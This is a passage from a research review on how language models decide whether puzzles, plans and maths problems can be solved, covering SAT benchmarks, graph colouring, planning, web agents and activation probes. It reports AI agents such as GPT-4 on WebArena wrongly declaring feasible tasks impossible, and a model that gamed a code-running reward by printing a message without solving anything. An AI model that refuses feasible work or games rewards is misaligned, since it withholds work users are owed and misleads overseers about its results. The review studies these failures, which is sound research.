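The models were less accurate on longer puzzles, but they did not answer "unsatisfiable" more often overall. From the shortest puzzles to the longest, false claims of unsatisfiability rose from 17.6% to 32.7%, while false claims of satisfiability rose more, from 29.9% to 60.7%. If satisfiable and unsatisfiable puzzles count equally and every error is the opposite verdict, the share of "unsatisfiable" answers fell from about 44% to 36%. The rise in false claims of unsatisfiability is therefore not good evidence on its own that the models treated length as a cue for unsatisfiability.

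GPT-4o is an extreme case. On the longest puzzles, it correctly judged 18.9% of the unsatisfiable ones and misjudged 18.9% of the satisfiable ones. If all of its replies contained a verdict, it answered "unsatisfiable" equally often whether or not a solution existed, so its verdict gave no information about whether a puzzle could be solved. It also answered "unsatisfiable" much less often than on short puzzles.

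The two DeepSeek models' results are more consistent with the claim that models answer "unsatisfiable" from surface cues. On the longest puzzles, R1 got 28.6% of the satisfiable ones wrong but only 16.4% of the unsatisfiable ones, and V3 also did somewhat worse on the satisfiable ones. R1 shows this pattern even though Hazra and colleagues had exempted it from their suggestion about length. But if R1 relied only on length, its accuracy on long unsatisfiable puzzles would have stayed high, and its errors there also rose. R1's tendency to end its search too early would explain its errors on satisfiable puzzles at least as well.

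SATBench puzzles average about 36 variables and 21 clauses, so their density, the number of clauses per variable, is low. Some clauses have only one literal, so the threshold for 3-SAT does not apply. A model that guessed from density as in random 3-SAT would call nearly all of the puzzles satisfiable. SATBench therefore tests whether length matters in ordinary-looking puzzles, but it provides little evidence about dense formulas.

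Wei and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether correct verdicts came with sound reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly called 83.0% of satisfiable puzzles satisfiable, but gave a valid assignment for only 46.1%. For o4-mini, the figures were 95.0% and 73.2%. These models often got credit for guessing that a solution existed. GPT-4o's judgments were right in 93% of the cases the researchers checked by hand, so its errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

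In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) found a similar lean towards "satisfiable" on formulas with two-part clauses. They built unsatisfiable formulas around a circular contradiction, in which setting a chosen variable to either true or false forces a chain of other values that ends by giving it the opposite value. They then added easily satisfied clauses unrelated to the contradiction. A quick, exact method exists for all formulas with two-part clauses, so the general hardness of 3-SAT can't explain a failure on them.

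Most models recognised fewer of these contradictions as the formulas grew from 5 to 100 clauses. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to zero for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, and from 91.7% to 40.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. If greater length had led these models to answer "unsatisfiable" more often, their accuracy would have risen. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy did rise, but only from zero to 20.0%, so it still missed most of the contradictions at every length.

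On satisfiable formulas from one family, with about ten clauses each, every model correctly answered "satisfiable" every time. Llama 3.3 70B gave a valid assignment only 1.7% of the time, while the other models did so 80% to 93% of the time. Scoring only the verdicts would have made Llama look as good as the models that usually found a solution.

### Newer models and solvers

Nearly all of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. An internal OpenAI model has since proved a major theorem about random formulas, that a fixed satisfiability threshold exists for every clause size from three upwards. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) explains the proof. The mathematician Carenini had proved the same result shortly before the model did. Earlier proofs covered only clauses of size two and sufficiently large clauses. The theorem does not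 give the threshold's value, so 4.267 remains an estimate for 3-SAT.

The OpenAI proof relies on frozen variables, which take the same value in every solution. Adding a clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable only if every variable in the clause is frozen at a value that doesn't satisfy the clause. The proof shows that few variables are frozen, on average, over the process of adding clauses. This limits how much random formulas can differ in the number of clauses at which they become unsatisfiable.

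Newer models have also improved at deciding whether a particular formula has a solution, which is a different task from proving a theorem about all large random formulas. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) tested several models on 525 SATBench puzzles at a high reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 5 got 93.0% right and GPT-5.6 Luna 92.0%, while the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got 56.0%, not far above guessing. It is unclear from the comparison whether the models could run code, which would make the task much easier.

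The scores are not split by true answer, but they limit how common false claims of unsatisfiability can be. If half of the puzzles were satisfiable and all of Claude Sonnet 5's errors were false "unsatisfiable" answers, it would have given that answer for about 14% of the satisfiable puzzles. The rate would be lower if any of its errors were false "satisfiable" answers. Some errors may come from the puzzles themselves, because Wei and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found that 3% of the translations from clause to sentence were wrong. The scores combine puzzles of all lengths, so the rate could be higher on the longest ones.

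GPT-4 Turbo came close to 100% on the menu puzzles by translating them for a solver, so it did not have to search for a solution itself. But Hazra and colleagues noted that a simple program could also translate puzzles with such a fixed format. SATBench's stories are more varied, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 97.2% on them after Sun and Meel trained it to write programs that call a solver. It scored 14.1% before training, mainly because fewer than a fifth of its replies contained an answer in the required format.

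The training also discouraged guessing. A correct answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost slightly more than one point, so guessing at random between the two verdicts scored worse on average than answering "I don't know". Hazra and colleagues' prompts did not offer that option.

A solver can still give a wrong verdict if the model mistranslates the problem. Sun and Meel gave their model an extra reward when its formula was logically equivalent to the original, and 94.0% of its final translations were. Without that reward, the model learned to collect the smaller reward for running code by loading a solver and printing a message, without solving anything. Only 80.6% of its translations were equivalent, and accuracy fell to 91.2%.

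Translation errors can also cause false claims of impossibility. If a model drops a "not" while translating a timetabling problem into a formula, the solver may correctly prove that the formula has no solution even though the original problem has one.

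## False claims of impossibility in graph colouring and planning

On random formulas, most models wrongly answered "satisfiable" more often than they wrongly answered "unsatisfiable". Reasoning models make the opposite error more often in graph colouring. Colouring a graph means giving each of its points, called vertices, one of a fixed number of colours so that no two vertices joined by a line, called an edge, have the same colour.

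### Eight vertices and four colours

In *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) tested four standard models and two reasoning models on graphs with four to eight vertices. Their second study, *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025), examined the causes of the errors and covered newer reasoning models. Its main test has 500 graphs with eight vertices, 50 for each number of edges from 14 to 23. Four colours are enough for 306 of these graphs.

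Each problem came in two wordings. The "Math" wording lists the edges between numbered vertices. The "Friends" wording lists friendships among eight people who will each wear a red, green, blue or yellow shirt to a party and don't want to match a friend. In both, the model must decide whether a colouring is possible and end with either a colouring or the word "Impossible". Each model answered every problem five times in each wording, giving 1,530 answers on colourable graphs per wording.

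Adding an edge to a graph, like adding a clause to a formula, can only rule out solutions. In a count of all eight-vertex graphs, 99.6% of those with 14 edges can be coloured with four colours, but only 3.4% of those with 23 edges can. The edge count determines whether an individual graph can be four-coloured only below 10 edges or above 24, so both answers are possible throughout the tested range.

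For almost every model, most errors were false impossibility claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, got more than 10% of its answers on colourable graphs wrong in the Math wording and more than 20% in the Friends wording. OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, both at high reasoning effort, did best, with no mistakes in the Math wording. In the Friends wording, o3-mini made two mistakes and Grok made five. Grok at high effort was the one exception to the pattern, since two of its mistakes were false impossibility claims and three were invalid colourings.

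The task probably explains part of this imbalance. A model that answers "possible" has to write out a colouring, which it can check before answering, while "impossible" needs no evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on formulas, by contrast, a model could answer "satisfiable" without giving an assignment.

Uncolourable graphs of this size are also easy to recognise. In the first study's full set of 1,307 eight-vertex graphs, every uncolourable graph but one contained five vertices that are all joined to each other. Five such vertices need five colours, so finding them proves the graph uncolourable. A reasoning model that looks for them will seldom call an uncolourable graph colourable.

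### Invented edges

While reading R1's working, Heyman and Zylberberg noticed that it sometimes relied on edges that the prompt did not list. A graph printed in their appendix shows how this can produce a false impossibility claim. It has 21 edges, which include every pair among vertices 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 except the pair 5 and 7. Vertices 1, 2 and 3 therefore need three different colours, and 5 and 7 must share the fourth. This works:

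- red: 1 and 6
- green: 0, 2 and 4
- blue: 3
- yellow: 5 and 7

If a model mistakenly adds an edge between vertices 5 and 7, it finds five vertices all joined to each other and concludes that the graph is uncolourable. The deduction is valid, but for a different graph. Overlooking an edge can't cause this error, just as overlooking a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

The researchers measured how often this happened by writing programs that searched the models' text for claims about edges, then checking the apparent false claims by hand. They also tested whether the invented edges, if real, would have made the verdict correct. The table gives four of their results. The last row comes from a harder set of 500 graphs, half of them colourable, with 12 vertices, 47 to 56 edges and six colours.

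| Model and wording | False impossibility claims | Share of answers on colourable graphs | Claims that the invented edges would make true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, Math | 39 | 2.5% | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Friends | 16 | 1.0% | 15 |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort, Math | 143 | 9.3% | 17 |
| Grok 3 Mini, high effort, Math, 12 vertices | 24 | 1.9% | 9 |

Invented edges could account for nearly all of the errors in the first two rows. This is an alternative to the shortcut explanation, because a model that misreads the graph and then reasons correctly is not judging it by length. However, the match does not prove that invented edges caused each error. In a dense graph, several different extra edges might each make colouring impossible, so some matches could be coincidences. Many answers with invented edges also did not end in a false claim of impossibility, sometimes because the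 model corrected the mistake.

At low effort, Grok 3 Mini made 126 false impossibility claims that this explanation doesn't cover. The true number may be somewhat smaller, since the search programs probably missed some invented edges. In these cases, Grok may have guessed from the look of the problem or stopped searching too early, as R1 did on some formulas. The published counts don't distinguish between these causes.

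### Graphs built around the likeliest mistake

The models most often invented an edge between the last two items in an ordering. In the Math wording this was the edge between 6 and 7, the two highest-numbered vertices, and in the Friends wording it was a friendship between George and Heather, the last two people on the list. In problems with 12 vertices it was the edge between 10 and 11. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may confuse items late in an ordering with one another, or fail to keep the prompt separate from their own working.

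This regularity let the researchers run a test that does not depend on reading the models' text. They built two new sets of colourable eight-vertex graphs, each with 100 graphs for every edge count from 20 to 23. One set was otherwise random. The other contained only graphs that lack the edge between vertices 6 and 7 and would become uncolourable if it were added. Each model answered every problem once in each wording.

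For almost all models and wordings, errors were more common on the dense random set than on the original test's colourable graphs, and most common on the targeted set. Nearly all the errors were false claims of impossibility. The share of these claims that could be explained by invented edges also rose greatly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Grok 3 Mini at low effort. Both models had made many unexplained errors on the original graphs.

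The increase between the two new sets is strong evidence for invented edges, because both sets have the same numbers of vertices and edges. A model that judged a graph by its edge count would do equally badly on both. However, a graph is more likely to qualify for the targeted set if it has several missing edges that would each make it uncolourable if added. The targeted graphs may therefore be slightly more constrained overall, which weakens the comparison. Using the same graphs with their vertices renumbered would remove this difference.

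The increase from the original graphs to the dense random set is harder to interpret. The dense graphs have more edges, so a model that uses the edge count as a cue would make more false impossibility claims on them. But every dense graph can also be made uncolourable by adding a single edge, while most of the sparser ones cannot. An invented edge is therefore more likely to change the answer on a dense graph.

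### Edge count at a fixed size

A smaller experiment, which began as a check on the first study, compares graphs that differ by a single edge. The first study had scored each colourable graph by how often a simple program could colour it one vertex at a time without changing a colour. In the Math wording, R1's error rate on eight-vertex graphs was about 3% where the program succeeded in 50% to 90% of its attempts and about 10.5% where it succeeded less often. For o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, the rates were about 4.5% and 16%. Heyman and Zylberberg concluded that these models' main weakness was searching through possibilities.

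But graphs that are hard for the program also tend to have more edges. For the second study, the researchers generated 2,000 random graphs with 19 or 20 edges, selected 711 colourable ones, and gave each to both models five times. With the edge count held fixed, the relationship reversed, and the models made fewer errors on graphs that were hard for the simple program. Heyman and Zylberberg can't explain the reversal, but they withdrew their earlier conclusion. The reversal is also evidence against unfinished search as the main cause of these errors, since a model that stops searching early should fail most often where a colouring is hard to find.

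The edge count still mattered. Both models had at least slightly higher error rates with 20 edges than with 19 in all three bands of difficulty. Since most errors on colourable graphs are false impossibility claims, these claims probably become more common as edges are added to a graph of fixed size. The shortcut could explain this, but so could invented edges, because each real edge brings a graph closer to being uncolourable. The researchers have published the models' answers, so others could check whether false impossibility claims still become more common with edge count in answers without invented edges.

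In the first study, the standard models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) were nearly 100% accurate on sparse graphs and became less accurate as edges were added. On the densest graphs, all of which are uncolourable, accuracy recovered completely for some combinations of model, problem size and wording, fell almost to zero for others, and ended up in between for the rest. A model could recover fully by guessing "impossible" from a high edge count, or by spotting groups of vertices that are all joined to each other, which are easy to find in dense graphs. Where accuracy fell almost to zero, the model kept offering colourings that could not work.

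### The wording of the question

In the first study, Heyman and Zylberberg also tested whether a slight change of phrasing alters the verdict. The usual Math wording asks whether a colouring is possible. A "demanding" version tells the model to colour every vertex, "or if this is impossible, say so". The researchers expected this version to discourage negative answers. Where the two versions gave clearly different results, the models tended to do worse with the demanding one, particularly on uncolourable graphs, as predicted. Exceptions included Claude 3.5 Sonnet on six-vertex graphs. The researchers did not test the reasoning models with the demanding version.

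The story used to present the problem also affected performance. With the Friends wording, a story about a party, Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were worse than average at solving colourable problems and better than average at recognising uncolourable ones. This is consistent with the story making them readier to answer "impossible", although some of the errors on colourable graphs were invalid colourings. The graph is the same in every wording, so these differences come from surface features other than the number of constraints.

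Llama gave no verdict in about 1.5% of its answers to seven-vertex problems in the Math wording, although the prompt did not offer this option. These answers usually gave the problem's complexity as the reason, and some followed an attempt that ended in a contradiction. GPT-4 Turbo gave a similar reason on the 49-clause formula but returned the output that meant "no solution".

### Plans that cannot exist

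In a planning problem, the solver must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. In Blocksworld, a standard example, a robot hand moves one block at a time to build specified stacks. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first publicly available reasoning model, on 600 solvable problems with three to five blocks. They also made 100 unsolvable problems by adding a condition that contradicts the rest of the goal. In their example, block c must be on d while d is on c.

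They ran the same test on a renamed version of Blocksworld in which random strings such as "j4gv801gnu2it0yj" replace the names of actions and facts. The logic of the problems is unchanged. These are o1-preview's results:

| Problem and response | Ordinary Blocksworld | Renamed Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable, correctly called impossible | 27% | 16% |
| Unsolvable, empty plan returned | 19% | 5% |
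| Unsolvable, full but invalid plan given | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable, wrongly called impossible | 0% | 11.5% |

Earlier models almost never called any problem impossible, whether or not it was. o1-preview sometimes did, but on the renamed problems it also called some solvable ones impossible. The printed prompts request a plan without mentioning that there might be none, and the prompt for unsolvable problems forbids any other output. o1-preview therefore made these claims unprompted, whereas Hazra and colleagues' prompts specified an output for "no solution".

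Valmeekam and colleagues counted empty plans as wrong, because an empty plan is correct only if the goal is already met. Under Hazra and colleagues' more lenient scoring, o1-preview would have received 46% instead of 27% on unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

Unfamiliar wording does not appear to act as a cue for "impossible". Renaming raised the share of solvable problems that the model called impossible from 0% to 11.5%, but it lowered the share for unsolvable problems, which such a cue should also have raised. In a set with equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable problems, the model would have answered "impossible" about 13.5% of the time in the ordinary wording and 13.8% in the renamed one, so the answer became far less accurate but hardly more frequent. On the renamed problems, the gap between 16% of 100 unsolvable problems and 11.5% of 600 solvable ones is small enough to be chance,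 so the answer was a poor indicator of whether a plan existed.

The model also had few chances to make a false impossibility claim on the ordinary problems, since it solved 587 of the 600. It solved 37.3% of the renamed problems when the prompt contained no worked example. Even if it had been equally likely in both versions to answer "impossible" when it failed to find a plan, it would have made far more false claims on the renamed problems.

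The two conditions differed in more than wording. The renamed problems came with one worked example, while the ordinary ones came with none. The renamed prompts were also probably longer, because random strings use more tokens than English words. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of unfamiliar names from the effect of length. A cleaner test would replace the usual names with unfamiliar ones that have the same number of tokens, and give the same number of examples in both conditions.

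*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a fuller version of the study, also tested o1-preview on 50 colouring problems with 20 vertices each. The prompt stated the exact number of colours each graph needs, so an answer of "impossible" would always be wrong. The model solved 64% of the problems without feedback, and 94% when a program checked each answer and reported any errors to the model for up to ten rounds. The program could reject claims of impossibility only because every graph was known to be colourable with the stated number of colours.

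### Puzzles that had no solution

Researchers can also pose an unsolvable puzzle by accident. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes and found that accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. One puzzle, River Crossing, asks how several actors and their agents can cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. For four or more pairs, the boat held three people.

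*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that this puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat. The models had therefore scored zero on impossible puzzles. Lawsen adds that they lost marks for correctly recognising the impossibility, but gives no example of a model doing so. The prompt asked for a list of boat moves, and the Apple team analysed only answers in that format, so a reply that no solution exists may not have been scored.

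The revised version of Shojaee and colleagues' paper drops the unsolvable cases, which have six or more pairs. The researchers argue that their conclusion stands because most models already fail with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. The correction is right, and so is their argument, since the unsolvable cases can't explain failures on a smaller puzzle that has a solution. However, the models fail that puzzle by making invalid moves, which is not evidence that they wrongly call puzzles impossible.

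The other main dispute concerned the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. Lawsen cites an output in which a model wrote that the pattern continues but that it would stop writing "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for 12 disks would have fitted within the 64,000-token limit, yet most models failed before reaching nine disks. Lawsen concludes that the models chose to shorten their answers. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials.

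Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end of the solution. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, it came at around move 40 of 255. Shortening the answer would explain a list of moves that stops early, but not an illegal move near the beginning. Neither side counted how many failures were lists that stopped early and how many were illegal moves.

Whoever is right about the scoring, the Apple study found that the models wrote more working as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though they were mostly far below their token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that cuts its search short when a problem is large would behave like this. If the task also allowed the answer "impossible", some of those shortened searches might end in false impossibility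 claims, but the Apple study did not test that.

### Agents that refuse feasible tasks

AI agents that operate websites and other software must also decide whether to carry on or declare a task impossible. *WebArena*, a 2023 benchmark, has 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as online shops and forums. A few are impossible, such as finding a shop's phone number when the site doesn't list one. GPT-4 wrongly called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible.

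Most of these errors came from one instruction telling the agent to stop if it believed the task was impossible. The researchers removed it and reran the test. The table gives success rates for agents that reasoned step by step.

| Model | Instruction to stop | Feasible tasks completed | Impossible tasks recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | included | 8.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4 | removed | 13.0% | 44.4% |
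| GPT-3.5 | included | 6.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | removed | 6.1% | 8.3% |

The percentages imply that only 36 of the 812 tasks were impossible. With the instruction included, GPT-4 recognised 28 of these but also rejected about 426 feasible tasks, so its claims of impossibility were right only about 6% of the time. Yet removing the instruction raised its success on feasible tasks by just 4.4 percentage points. GPT-4 would have failed most of the feasible tasks it rejected anyway, so it would usually have been right to say that it couldn't do them.

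The instruction does not necessarily cause this behaviour, since people who received largely the same guidelines completed 77.3% of the feasible tasks in a sample and recognised all of the impossible ones. The researchers did not compare GPT-4's verdicts on longer and shorter tasks, so its behaviour is better described as an answer bias triggered by the prompt than as a response to task length.

More recent studies show that agents can reject far fewer feasible tasks, but they often then attempt more impossible ones. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) tested several ways of judging whether an instruction can be carried out on a screen, using 54 infeasible instructions that mostly referred to buttons or other elements that were missing. The method that wrongly rejected the fewest feasible instructions (3.3%) caught 68.5% of the infeasible ones. Another method caught 78.0% but rejected more feasible ones.

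Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* that the opposite error, continuing with a task that can't be completed, is still common. They took tasks that agents had completed with a set of software tools and removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. Their prompt told the agents to reply "STOP" if a required tool was missing. Nine models carried on anyway, in from 23.5% of the tasks for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B.

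Having one model plan the task and another carry it out reduced this error sharply. Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of the impossible tasks when working alone, but only 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. However, Cheng and colleagues tested these pairs only on impossible tasks. A planner that always answered "STOP" would have scored 0%, so the result doesn't show whether the pairs were better at judging feasibility or just more likely to stop.

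In *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), a separate step decides whether a task is feasible before the agent changes anything on a computer. This step inspects files and open windows, and searches the web if necessary. In a set of 361 tasks, it rejected 20 of the 27 infeasible ones and none of the feasible ones. GPT-4 had rejected more than half of the feasible tasks in WebArena. The models and tasks are too different to credit the inspection alone for the improvement, but the result shows that an agent can recognise most impossible tasks without rejecting feasible ones.

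## Unsolvable mathematics problems and the model's internal signals

A model's written reasoning often leaves the cause of its verdict unclear, so some researchers instead examine its activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer of the network. They usually use a probe, such as the classifier Boppana and colleagues used to predict R1's final answers. A linear probe, as used in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and the probe's score measures how far the activations lie along it.

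A probe that separates solvable problems from unsolvable ones may be detecting something other than solvability, such as length if the unsolvable problems are longer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's code would work. Prompt length alone predicted success better than chance, so the researchers removed the part of the activations that length could linearly predict before training the probe.

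A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out. Only an intervention can test that. In activation patching, researchers replace some activations with those from a different input and see whether the output changes. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text. If steering towards "unsolvable" makes a model reject solvable problems, that direction can influence its answer, although strong steering may create activations that never occur in normal use.

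### Separate signals for solvability and for the verdict

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained two linear probes on each of seven open models. One predicts whether a problem is solvable, which they call knowledge, and the other predicts whether the model's response treats it as solvable. They used ReliableMath, a benchmark with 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing essential information or adding a contradiction. One variant asks for the number of licence plates with two different letters that "must be the same". Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170, although the solvability probe scored the problem as unsolvable.

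The table shows results for the four models that the researchers also steered. AUC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random example from one group than to a random example from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | AUC for solvability | AUC for the model's verdict | Effect of steering on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | large |
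| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | large |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | none detected |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | none detected |

The solvability probes scored between 0.655 and 0.872 across all seven models. Xiros and colleagues report no check on prompt length, though removing information tends to shorten a problem and adding a contradiction tends to lengthen it. Either edit can also leave odd wording behind. The probes read activations from the model's response, so some of the signal may come from what the model has already written about the flaw. But in the reasoning models, the probes predicted solvability better than chance from the start of the working.

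Many of these problems are also unsolvable in a different sense from an unsatisfiable formula. If a word problem omits a price, many answers fit and the right one cannot be determined. Deleting a clause from a satisfiable formula, by contrast, never makes it unsatisfiable. A probe that detects missing information may therefore be uninformative about formulas with too many constraints. The contradictory variants are closer to unsatisfiable formulas because no answer fits them. But the contradiction about licence plates lies within a single sentence, while refuting the 49-clause formula took 13 clauses.

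### What steering changed

Without steering, Qwen3-4B treated about 1% of the solvable problems as unsolvable. Pushing its activations towards "unsolvable" along the verdict direction, alone or combined with the solvability direction, raised this to roughly 60% to 80% at high strengths. An internal signal can therefore cause false impossibility claims in this model. The verdict direction was fitted to predict such answers, so its effect is unsurprising. The solvability direction alone also raised the rate far above 1%, but the two directions overlap considerably in Qwen3-4B, so part of that effect may come from the verdict direction.

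In Gemma and Llama, the same method changed the probes' readings but not the abstention rate, so the signal the probes read had a detectable effect on the verdict in only some models. An earlier study that Xiros and colleagues cite also found that steering along a solvability direction did not change final answers.

In the Qwen models, false abstentions stayed low when the researchers steered only at tokens where the solvability probe already favoured "unsolvable". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, also used a probe to decide when to intervene, but they inserted a written instruction instead of changing the activations. Their probes classified maths problems as answerable or unanswerable while five reasoning models worked on them, and most were over 80% accurate by the end of the working. When a probe detected an unanswerable problem, the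 program inserted an instruction to answer "I don't know" if information was missing.

On one test set, this raised abstention on unanswerable problems from 21.1% to 73.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 69.7% to 67.3%, and no model lost more than 2.5 points. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the models wrongly abstained on answerable problems, but a large rise would probably have reduced accuracy more. The method shows that the probe is a useful trigger for abstention, but it does not show that the model itself relies on the signal.

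### Prompts in three languages

In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) translated ReliableMath into French and Greek and tested six models. A single probe trained on all the available languages worked at least as well as separate probes for each language, so the signal is unlikely to depend on particular English words. But a translated unsolvable problem still lacks the same information and still differs in length from the solvable original, so the result does not rule out a length cue.

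The models mostly made false solvability claims. Under a standard prompt to solve the problem, the two Qwen models abstained on only about a quarter of the unsolvable problems, and most of the others did so less often. Mentioning that a problem might be unsolvable raised abstention sharply in every model. It also led to false abstentions, which Gemma and the Qwen models made more often in French and Greek than in English. In two Llama models, one given extra training in Greek and the other in French, false abstentions rose sharply in the language of that training.

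Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also measured how often the probe agreed with the model's verdict. On unsolvable problems in English, agreement for Gemma rose from 27.1% under the standard prompt to 76.2% when the prompt mentioned unsolvability. They interpret low agreement as a failure to express an internal belief. However, nearly four-fifths of the benchmark's problems are unsolvable, so the probe may lean towards "unsolvable". If so, agreement on unsolvable problems would rise whenever the model abstained more, whatever its activations represented.

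### Impossible questions matched for length

Du and Hu (2026) controlled their prompts much more carefully in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*. They made 800 pairs of maths questions and 800 pairs of questions about Python code. The two questions in a pair concern the same kind of operation and have similar wording, but only one has a valid answer. The impossible ones include 84 ÷ 0 and Python expressions that cause an error. Prompt length alone was no better than guessing at distinguishing the two groups (AUC 0.498).

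Their probe uses the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Across eleven models and both subjects, its AUC averaged 0.939 and never fell below 0.841. This is much better evidence than ReliableMath provides that models have an internal signal of impossibility that does not depend on length.

Other surface cues remain, because a model can recognise division by zero from the zero and an invalid square root from the minus sign. In results for an earlier set of eight models, the AUC was at least 0.999 for square roots of negative numbers, but between 0.552 and 0.958 for matrices that have no inverse. Seeing that the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has no inverse, for example, requires calculating 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0 or noticing that one row is twice the other. The high average therefore comes partly from questions that are visibly impossible, unlike most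 unsatisfiable formulas.

Du and Hu also show that a benchmark can be misleading when its answerable and unanswerable questions aren't matched for length. On one set of school-level maths problems, length alone separated the two kinds almost perfectly. On a subset matched for length, their probe still reached 0.799, so it was also detecting something other than length.

They then steered four models, using 50 answerable and 50 impossible prompts per model in each subject. Before steering, the models acknowledged the impossibility in just under half of usable replies to impossible prompts and gave an ordinary answer in the rest. False claims of impossibility were much rarer. The published percentages imply that the models answered at least 376 of the 400 answerable prompts normally, so at most 6% of replies to those prompts were false claims.

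Adding the impossibility direction made the models call more prompts invalid. Mistral 7B switched to calling answerable maths prompts invalid 33 percentage points more often than when a random vector of the same size was added, and code prompts 35 points more often. Subtracting the direction made the model answer impossible prompts that it had previously called invalid. In the other three models, the effect on answerable maths prompts was only 7 to 20 points, and strong steering often made the output unintelligible.

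### Signals of difficulty

A model might call a long formula unsatisfiable because its activations represent the formula as difficult. Several studies have found such signals. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes that read activations before the model answered predicted how difficult problems are for people, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. The probes predicted the model's own success less well, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, they predicted its success less well as it reasoned for longer. The probes did better than predictions based on prompt length or word frequency.

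Part of such a signal may still come from surface cues. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), surface features explained about half of the variation in a difficulty probe's readings. To test whether a Qwen model uses the signal, the researchers pushed its activations along the difficulty direction. This changed the probe's readings in later layers but not the length of the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that difficulty was no easier to read from the prompt in reasoning models than in comparable standard models.

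None of these studies tested whether a difficulty signal makes a model declare a problem impossible, though Du and Hu come closest. Their impossibility direction separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an AUC of 0.96, but it separated hard answerable questions from easy ones with an AUC of only 0.61. So it isn't mainly a difficulty signal, at least on those questions. A direct test for formulas would be to steer a model along a difficulty direction while it judges satisfiable formulas of one fixed length, and count how often it answers "unsatisfiable".

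### Training models to recognise unsolvable problems

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, used problems that are closer to satisfiability problems. Besides competition maths problems with inserted contradictions, their set includes mazes, number puzzles and graphs in which the model must find a route that visits every vertex once. Programs confirmed which puzzles have no solution.

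During training, the model earned one point for a correct solution or for correctly calling a problem unsolvable, and nothing for a wrong solution. It lost half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. It could also answer that a problem was beyond its capabilities, which earned points only if its success rate on that problem was below a target.

Peng and colleagues explain the penalty with a calculation. Let p be the probability that a problem is unsolvable, and suppose the model can solve only 10% of the solvable ones. Trying to solve a problem scores 0.1(1 − p) points on average. Without a penalty, answering "unsolvable" scores p on average, which is higher when p exceeds about 9%. With the penalty, it scores p − 0.5(1 − p), which is higher only when p exceeds 37.5%. A weak model can therefore still score higher by guessing. If half of the problems are unsolvable, always answering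 "unsolvable" averages 0.25 points per problem, compared with 0.05 for trying.

The table gives results before and after training, in percent.

| Model and problems | Solvable, solved before | Solvable, solved after | Unsolvable, recognised before | Unsolvable, recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, all | 43.4 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard mazes | 13.3 | 65.8 | 64.5 | 89.0 |
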